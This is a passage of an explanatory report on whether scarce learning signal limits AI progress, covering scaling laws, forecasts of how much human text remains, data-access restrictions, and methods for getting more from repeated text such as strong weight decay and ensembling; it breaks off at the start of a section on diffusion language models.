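# Whether a shortage of learning signal limits AI progress: training data, checkable rewards and tasks without automatic checks

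## What a learning signal is and why it might run short

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random. The model works through examples or tasks in batches, and after each batch a training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. The learning signal is the information the procedure uses to find that direction. For today's models, the two main forms of learning signal are the next word of a text and a score on something the model has produced.

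For most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by using more computing power in training. But models also need something to learn from, and some researchers now argue that this learning signal is becoming scarcer than computing power.

### Predicting the next word

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns grammar, meaning and broad knowledge of the world from huge amounts of unlabelled text (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*). The model usually learns by predicting the next token, the unit of text it reads and writes, which is about three quarters of an English word.

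When a language model predicts the last word of "She filled the kettle and made a pot of tea" from the words before it, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give 60% to "tea", 25% to "coffee" and a very small probability to "soup". The training procedure then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real word, "tea". At 60% the loss is about 0.5; at 1% it would have been 4.6. Pre-training reduces the average loss over the whole body of text.

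The exercise is easy to grade because the text supplies the answers, and a model can learn a great deal from it because guessing well in a physics textbook or a court ruling requires some knowledge of physics or law. But because the signal comes from text, a developer who wants more of it needs either more text or a way for the model to learn more from the same text.

### Attempt, score, adjust

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the method as a cycle of sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the model towards the correct answers, and repeating with the same questions.

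One of his examples is a homework problem in which the model has to add up the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working, and a few lines of code pick out the final answer and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. He contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. There is no stored answer for that, so a grader has to judge whether the explanation is clear, accurate, complete and helpful.

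Developers have long relied on human raters for requests of that kind. The raters rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their rankings, and its scores serve as the reward. When an automatic check does the scoring instead, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, and a checkable task is one whose result a program can grade easily and reliably.

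### Why more computing power calls for more text

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For most models, it is within a few per cent of 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections takes four more operations.

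A developer with a fixed budget therefore has a choice between a large model that reads little and a smaller one that reads more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best split. They summarised the results in a scaling law, a fitted formula for the loss, which now carries the name of their test model, Chinchilla:

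L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because language is not fully predictable (she might have made coffee). The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their training runs.

The original constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from the research institute Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published chart and traced the error to rounding and to a fitting routine that had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. The correction matters in practice because the original constants implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20.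 The lower figure is in line with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used and with how they trained Chinchilla.

The table shows results from the corrected formula. Gopher was an earlier model with roughly the same training compute as Chinchilla. The last three rows are hypothetical and extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the formula.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
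|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute, all spent on size | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited size, Chinchilla's text | no limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

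An infinitely large model trained once on Chinchilla's text would have a slightly higher loss than a 700-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text. Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. For example, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Each penalty shrinks only when its own ingredient grows, so it is best to increase model size and training text together. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer who doubles the size of the model should also double the text, so with a hundred times more compute, both should grow about tenfold. They projected that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the total usable stock of public human text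 is about 300 trillion tokens.

That larger model would take about 10^28 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs already use more than 10^26 FLOP, and training compute is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach 10^28 FLOP in less than three years. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower figure, fourfold a year, for pre-training compute alone. Even at that rate, the ideal amount of training text doubles every year, while the paper puts growth in web text at only 3% a year.

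The formula is only a guide to this gap. It describes models trained on fresh text, mostly in a single pass, so it doesn't account for what a second or tenth pass would add. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This practice is called overtraining, and Kim and colleagues cite ratios of up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Overtraining further increases the amount of text needed for a model of a given size.

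### Three claims that travel together

The best-known warning came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. He argued that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet", and that AI has reached "peak data". The Decoder reported that he compared training data to fossil fuel. He concluded that pre-training "as we know it" would "unquestionably end", as quoted in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. According to a news report that Low (2024) reposted, he also said that the existing data could still take AI further, a concession that later retellings tend to omit.

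The talk is history now. DeepSeek R1, the openly published model that did much to spread RLVR, came out the following month, and the argument has since grown to take in what happened next. In its current form it contains three claims:

1. Human text is running out, relative to the compute available to train on it.
2. Checkable tasks are the main replacement.
3. Fields without automatic checks will therefore progress more slowly.

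Many people hold the claim about replacement but have no interest in the other two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, which work through a problem at length before answering. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that all major general-purpose models now go through such training, and that progress has been greatest on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify.

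The claim about slow fields draws heavily on Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy argues that progress on a task depends on how far an AI can "practice" it. To practice, the AI must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes him as saying that this drives the "jagged" frontier of progress, meaning the models' mixture of brilliance and incompetence.

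It is easy to hear all this as a single argument, but any of the claims can hold while the others fail.

Even if text is running short, something other than checkable tasks might fill the gap. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens and looked for better ways to use them. They estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match their best one. Their experiments were tiny (Chinchilla was trained on 7,000 times as much text), but if the savings hold at full scale, checkable tasks could matter little even when text is scarce.

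Even if text were plentiful, developers might turn to checkable tasks simply because training on them works. In Lambert's account of 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 succeeded, and the rest of the industry soon made the same kind of training a priority.

Fields without automatic checks might also lag for reasons unrelated to checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists household robotics and languages with little digital presence among the things current systems handle badly. Robots have to deal with awkward objects and unexpected events, and languages with few speakers online have little text to train on. Slow progress in such a field is therefore weak evidence that the lack of automatic checks is the cause.

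Finally, even if text is short and checkable tasks are the main replacement, the slow fields predicted in the third claim may not appear. That prediction assumes that skill does not transfer far from the field in which a model practised, so that a model drilled in mathematics gets no better at law. It also assumes that nobody finds an adequate substitute for the automatic check, such as a second model that grades essays against a list of criteria. Both assumptions are open to dispute. On the first, Lambert reports that the gains do carry over to new questions and to some fields outside the training, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts disagree about whether they extend beyond mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence comes from.

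### What "limits" can mean

People who say that a shortage of signal limits AI may be predicting very different things. They may mean that improvement will stop, that it will slow each year, or that it will continue as fast as ever but each step will cost more.

Computing presented Sutskever's talk as a warning of a ceiling on pre-training, which is hard to reconcile with his concession about existing data. Ceilings also depend on the training method. Kim and colleagues hit one when they followed standard practice on a small fixed text, where the loss began to rise with too many passes over the data or too many parameters. They then made weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, up to thirty times stronger than usual. On the same text, the loss now fell as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43, and averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the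 estimated floor to 3.34.

The more common worry about reinforcement learning is its rising cost. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premise that this training may already use about as much compute as pre-training, and argues that ten or a hundred times more of it would mean roughly ten or a hundred times more compute in total. This is an overestimate, because the total would rise only about 5.5-fold or 50-fold if pre-training stayed the same. Even so, the increase would be expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. It also describes how higher costs can slow the growth in compute if revenue disappoints and investors stop paying.

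The same report contains the most direct reply to claims of a ceiling. It cites forecasts that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. These forecasts extend only to 2030, and they allow for rising costs. The report also notes disagreement over whether a scarcity of high-quality data will force developers to change their methods.

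Sutskever's own concern had also changed by November 2025. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* describes him as puzzled that models did so well on tests and so poorly in practical use. He called their ability to generalise "inadequate" and wondered whether reinforcement learning or poorly chosen data was to blame. More of the same signal would not resolve this concern, because it is about what models learn from the signal.

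The claim about slow fields compares rates of improvement, so it doesn't depend on a ceiling. A field could improve quickly by ordinary standards and still support the claim if it improved more slowly than mathematics and code.

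## How much human text is left

The claim that human text is running out rests largely on one forecast, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024). Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply at 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that the largest training runs would first use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

### Counting the web

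Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index as a proxy for the searchable web. They picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, measured how often each appeared in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They also depend on where the result counts come from, because Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as its interface for programmers.

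An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so 250 billion pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers used a range for each input rather than a single number, and their median estimate was a little higher, at 510 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted the total in two ways. They lowered it because a lot of web text is too poor to be worth training on. Other teams had removed the worst pages and measured how the resulting models performed, and from those experiments Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 40% of web text is usable once duplicates are gone. They then raised the total by a factor of two to five, because a model still learns something when it is trained on the same text again. With middling values of 20% and three, 510 trillion tokens become about 300 trillion.

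That figure represents only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, which the forecast counts roughly three times.

As a check, the researchers also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up all earlier years gave a total of 3,100 trillion. This includes text behind logins, so it is an upper limit on what a search engine can reach. The searchable part seems to grow slowly, if at all. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, possibly because old pages disappear as fast as new ones arrive, or because Google keeps the index to a fixed size. For their forecast, the researchers assumed that the searchable part grows by 0% to 10% a year.

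In the 2022 version of the forecast, high-quality text ran out by 2024. That version assumed a stock of about 10 trillion good tokens, roughly half of them from curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Other teams later showed experimentally that carefully filtered web text can be better training data than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding about training repeatedly on the same text raised it again. Together, these findings delayed the projected date by four years, although people had not written much more in the meantime. The stock therefore depends on what developers know how to use as well as on how much text exists.

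### When demand catches up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data by averaging the projections from two methods. The first extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. The second estimates dataset size from training compute, using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

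Training compute C is about 6ND, and at 20 tokens per parameter N equals D/20. Substituting this gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore:

D = √(20C/6)

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For that much compute, the formula gives about 41 trillion tokens. Using all 300 trillion would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 54 times as much. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, training runs would reach that limit about two and a half years after Grok 4, around the start of 2028. The forecast's median year is also 2028.

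Overtraining uses up the stock of text sooner. At 100 tokens per parameter, a developer reaches 300 trillion tokens with 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, an amount of compute that training runs would reach a year and a half after Grok 4. The table shows the same calculation for the low and high ends of the stock estimate.

| Usable stock | Compute at 20 tokens per parameter | Years after Grok 4 | Compute at 100 tokens per parameter | Years after Grok 4 |
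|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.1 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.1 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.5 | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 4.0 | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.0 |

A tenfold error in the estimated stock of text, such as from miscounting web pages, would move the date it runs out by only about three years, because demand for text more than doubles every year in this calculation.

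The growth rate of compute is the weaker assumption. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in training compute slowed to the same pace, the middle row's estimate at 20 tokens per parameter would rise from 2.5 years to 4.4, moving the date to late 2029. Developers can temporarily increase training compute faster than chip sales grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute.

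Demand for text already seems to have grown more slowly than the formula implies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pre-training to a chip shortage and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The formula also treats all training compute as pre-training. If half of Grok 4's compute had gone into reinforcement learning, the model would have needed about 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

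After using up the stock, developers could still make progress by training ever larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would sustain progress for another three to six years, at a falling rate, before it levelled off.

### What developers disclose

The forecast period has begun, so the forecast can now be compared with the training sets that developers report. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion a year later. Several later figures are similar to Qwen3's or smaller. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion for its smaller model and 33 trillion for its larger one, and an NVIDIA model card from August 2026 gives "more than 20 trillion".

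At the forecast's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, training sets would have grown from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to nearly 60 trillion by 2026. Epoch AI has since put the growth rate at 3.7-fold a year, which would bring them to well over 100 trillion by 2026. The disclosed sizes are clearly below both projections.

This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks, because the developers who publish token counts mostly have much less compute than the leaders. DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so pre-training it took about 10^25 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the figure for Grok 4. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with that much compute would use only about 6 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used more than five times as many. The comparison is rough because they fitted the rule to models that use every parameter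 for every token. A developer with fifty times the compute that exceeded the rule by as much would need far more text than any of the amounts in these reports.

Whether the leaders use more is unknown. OpenAI did not report the size of GPT-4's training set, and Google did not report Gemini Ultra's. Some developers of openly downloadable models no longer report it either. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), which tries to infer models' training data from their published parameters, notes that no token count has been given for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the successor to Qwen3, or for two other recent models. Outside estimates can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 23 trillion for a smaller model released on the same day, but explains neither number. If the larger figure were right, OpenAI would have used half the estimated stock on a mid-sized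 model in 2025.

Even a disclosed count is hard to set against a stock of human text, for several reasons:

- **Tokens differ in length.** The developers of *Motif 3* (2026), a model with a strong Korean component, report 12.5 trillion tokens. They estimate that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with other developers' methods of splitting text.
- **Some of the tokens are not text.** Meta says that it trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion tokens drawn from text, images and video.
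- **Some of the text is not human.** The Decoder reports that other models wrote more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee.
- **Some of the tokens may be repeats.** Our World in Data (2026) explains that Epoch AI's measure of dataset size counts each item once, however often the model sees it. Developers who report how many tokens they trained on may be counting every pass.

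The last of these changes how much text is left. If DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens are all distinct human text, DeepSeek has already used about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens behind the 300 trillion estimate. Comparing the training set with the full 300 trillion would understate that share, at 11%.

Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its estimate of the stock. In May 2026 its web page still showed the June 2024 figures from Villalobos and colleagues. According to Data Stewards, the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey, repeats the range of 2026 to 2032.

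### Blocks, rulings and licences

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes text whose owners don't allow anyone to train on it. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined about 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Within a year, owners had used robots.txt to close off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection. Among the collection's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Terms of service that restrict crawling covered 45% of all the text in C4.

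A 5% loss is small compared with the uncertainty in an estimate that ranges from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The 28% figure is more worrying for developers because it covers the text they most want. Neither kind of restriction removes copies that developers collected earlier, and a crawler can ignore robots.txt. A law-abiding developer therefore mainly loses access to new text. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, added a stronger barrier by blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

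US courts have so far ruled more favorably for AI developers than many publishers hoped. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, another judge also ruled for the developer, but warned that training without permission would often be unlawful if it flooded the market with competing works. Other courts may still rule differently. But the *Bartz* ruling suggests that developers can enlarge their supply of training text by buying and scanning printed books, which counts of web pages leave out.

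Developers also pay for access. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were competing for high-quality data and sometimes paying for it, and both companies signed agreements with the discussion site Reddit that year. Such deals add little to the total. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all of Reddit comes to about 0.6 trillion tokens, or 0.2% of the usable stock. The buyer gets protection from a lawsuit, a steady flow of new text and good conversation on many subjects.

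### Private text, sound and pictures

People write far more in private than they publish. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much by looking at each large platform in turn. For Facebook, they assumed three billion users who each write one post and five comments a month, which gives about 100 trillion tokens over ten years. They then divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic to estimate how much text there is on all the parts of the web that search engines can't reach. The estimates ranged from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook, and averaged 760 trillion.

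Instant messages would add over 1,000 trillion more tokens, though that estimate contains a conversion error. It counts an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about seven. With that correction, Meta's messaging apps would produce about 260 trillion tokens a year instead of the 165 trillion in the paper. The error hardly matters because the inputs are accurate only to within a factor of ten.

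If developers could use all of this, the total would reach about 3,000 trillion tokens, and they would run out about a year and a half later. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use it all, because training on private messages would seriously breach privacy, much of the writing is poor, and the text is split among competing companies.

Meta, one of those companies, has nevertheless started training on its users' data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the training data for Llama 4 included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with the company's assistant, Meta AI. These are not private messages, but most developers have no comparable source. As public text runs short, a developer's supply of training data may depend more on its other businesses.

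Sound and video are harder to measure in tokens than text is, though transcripts are the simplest case. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, so Villalobos and colleagues set an upper limit of four or five tokens per second of speech. Users upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year. Even if somebody talked through every second, ten years of uploads would yield about 40 trillion tokens, less than half of the distinct text on the searchable web.

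Images and video might add more training data. By one estimate, an image holds about as much information as three tokens of text, though the software that prepares images for a model often turns each one into hundreds of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed a value in between, 30 tokens, for each image and each second of video. They published a total of 1,350 trillion tokens for all video, but multiplying their inputs gives about three times that. They conclude that images and video would not change the forecast much, because demand would soon catch up with even a stock several times larger.

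This conclusion depends on the value of 30, which is little more than a guess. In *the data wall is important*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubts that video transcripts would add much. Another replies that a model could learn to predict the next frame of a video as it does the next token, and that a frame holds far more data than a token. A frame does hold more raw data, but much of it repeats the previous frame. It is also unclear how much predicting frames would teach a model about law or chemistry. Astronomy and genomics together produce data equivalent to about a million trillion tokens, but most of it is also noisy or repetitive, and nobody has shown that it makes a language model better at tasks outside those fields.

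### Better text or more text

Some people think the number of remaining tokens is the wrong measure. In *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant argues that developers in some sense ran out of data a while ago, and that progress continued because they started making better data. Another participant compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' rules into software by hand. Developers now pay specialists to record their reasoning on many examples, and the model learns to imitate that reasoning.

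There is good evidence that quality matters. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, a model did best when researchers kept only the top 10% of a web collection, and adding the rest seemed no better than training on the top 10% again. But the forecast already allows for this, since its 300 trillion tokens exclude most of the web. A stricter standard would shrink the stock, which would bring forward the date it runs out unless the model learned enough more from each remaining token to make up for the loss.

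So far, selecting better web text has brought only moderate gains. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which it helped about as much as a 20% larger training set, and another in which it helped less than tripling the amount of text. Both studies date from 2023, so developers have had time to improve their filters. Even so, a 20% gain covers only about three months of growth in demand at the rates used in the table.

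The argument about coverage is stronger, because filtering can't supply text that nobody has written. The web has far more writing about films than about how an experienced engineer tracks down a fault in a particular machine. A model that lacks the engineer's knowledge would gain little from another trillion tokens of ordinary web text, but might gain a lot from a few thousand well-chosen examples. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out coverage, and suggest working out which skills are valuable and what data models would need to learn them.

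Specialists can fill gaps of this kind, but they can't write enough to replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, without pausing to think, would produce about 70 trillion words a year for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is almost 90 trillion tokens, slightly less than the distinct text behind their estimate.

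## Getting more from the same text

A model trained on the same text a second time picks up some of what it missed on the first pass. After many passes, it starts to memorise particular sentences instead of learning patterns that apply to other text. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, but its loss on text held out of training stops falling and then rises. This is called overfitting, and it limits how much a developer can gain from repetition.

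### How much a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how much models learn from repeated text. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. The first was trained only on fresh text, and the second made four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss on held-out text was 0.5% higher.

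The researchers described their results by replacing the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, "effective" number:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a constant that controls how fast repeats lose their value. It was estimated at about 15, which makes each repeat worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and forty are worth 14.9. The total can't exceed 16, however many passes are made. Villalobos and colleagues relied on this kind of result when they multiplied the amount of distinct text on the web by roughly three to account for repeats.

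The formula cannot represent overfitting, because D′ can only grow. Yet some of the models did get worse, including those that made 44 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues left overfitting out because they expected that suitable regularisation (any change to training that discourages memorising) could prevent it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same rise in loss after too many repeats, both in ordinary pre-training and in later training on a narrower subject.

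Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting into the formula. They count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and then add a separate penalty for repetition:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P · R^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. With the fitted constants, doubling the repeats roughly triples the penalty, and doubling the size of the model multiplies it by 2.5. The table applies the formula to 200 million distinct tokens.

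| Passes | Data penalty | Repetition penalty, 250 million parameters | Loss, 250 million parameters | Repetition penalty, 500 million parameters | Loss, 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 0 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 0.01 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 0.08 | 3.23 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 0.34 | 3.29 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 1.23 | 4.03 |

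The smaller model performs best after eight passes over the text, and the larger one after about five. After sixteen passes, the larger model performs worse than it would after only one.

The two papers also gave opposite advice on how to use extra compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues favoured smaller models and more passes over the text, while Lovelace and colleagues favour larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla formula that the 2023 paper started from, which had been fitted to another team's training runs. That formula explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 paper's single-pass runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted it to the paper's own runs, it explained 99%, and the advice reversed.

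They also trained a model with the size and number of passes that each formula gives. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the older one gave 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 lower. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the runs used for fitting stop at one billion parameters and sixteen passes.

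### Five times less text

The usual way to limit memorising is weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the repetition penalty by about 70%. It also made the model worse when it saw each text only once, which helps to explain why developers with plenty of fresh text have kept weight decay low.

Kim and colleagues pushed this much further in their experiments on 200 million tokens, which set no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each made its best number of passes. The lowest loss was 3.75. (Losses from different papers are not comparable, because the papers use different text and split it into tokens differently.)

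Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay, the number of passes and the size of each training step together for every model. For the largest models, the best weight decay was 3.2 instead of 0.1, with eight passes over the text. Loss then fell steadily across four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, along a simple curve, with N in billions:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The first term approaches zero as N grows, leaving a limit of 3.43. Kim and colleagues compare methods by these limits (asymptotes) rather than by results at a particular budget.

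Ensembling, which averages the predictions of separately trained models, lowers the limit. The models differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they read the text. One explanation the researchers cite is that a passage often contains several clues to what comes next. A single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models pick up different ones. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough to beat 3.43. The asymptote fell from 3.34 to 3.27 when each model made more passes over the text with less weight decay. Each model then memorised a little more, but averaging cancelled much of the damage. When both the number and the size of the models grew without limit, the asymptote was 3.17.

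The paper's fivefold saving (5.17 times) refers to that last figure, which no trained model has reached. The paper's best trained ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much text, and the best single model to using 2.09 times as much.

An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. To avoid this, the researchers had such an ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the new model's was 3.36, and that of the best ordinary model of the same size was 3.57. The new model retained 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that ordinary model at an eighth of the ensemble's size.

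Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data, but the comparison favors the ensemble. The single model used another team's published settings, and training in smaller batches had by itself raised the score on 4 billion tokens by almost four points. With retuned settings, a model trained on the full collection might have scored higher than the ensemble.

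### What would have to hold at full scale

Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. Loss fell at almost the same rate for the standard and improved recipes, which would mean the fivefold saving holds for any amount of text. But the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports are about 20,000 times the largest amount tested.

Over that distance, small errors in the fitted curves matter a lot. The curves for the different recipes level off at losses between 1.89 and 1.96, and the researchers suggest that the true floor may be the same for all of them. At 33 trillion tokens, the standard recipe's curve is only about 0.1 above its floor. If the 0.07 difference between the floors is real, it could erase most of the saving or make it several times larger.

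Compute is the other obstacle. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 200 million tokens has seven parameters per token, 140 times the usual ratio. At that ratio, a developer with 100 trillion distinct tokens would train a model with 700 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes over the text would take about 3.4 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly 7,000 times the figure for Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level about five and a half years after Grok 4, well after the text is forecast to run out. An ensemble of five such models, each making twice as many passes, would take ten times as much compute.

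Smaller budgets bring smaller savings. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) measured how the savings grow with the budget. They trained on 100 million tokens. When they followed Lovelace and colleagues' recipe, which keeps weight decay the same for every model, the predicted loss fell to 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP and then rose. When they adjusted the settings to each model's size and number of passes and used ensembles, they reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. They derived the settings from small runs and tested them at up to twelve times the compute. This is encouraging because finding the best settings by trial and error would be too expensive at the scale of Grok 4.

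For some languages, these experiments are already at a realistic scale. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that one web collection, after filtering, has about 100 million tokens each in Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. A developer would normally add text in a language with more data, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the repetition formulas to such mixtures of scarce and plentiful text.

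### Learning to fill in blanks

Another proposal is to change what the model predicts. A diffusion language model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same sentence gives the model a slightly different task each time.

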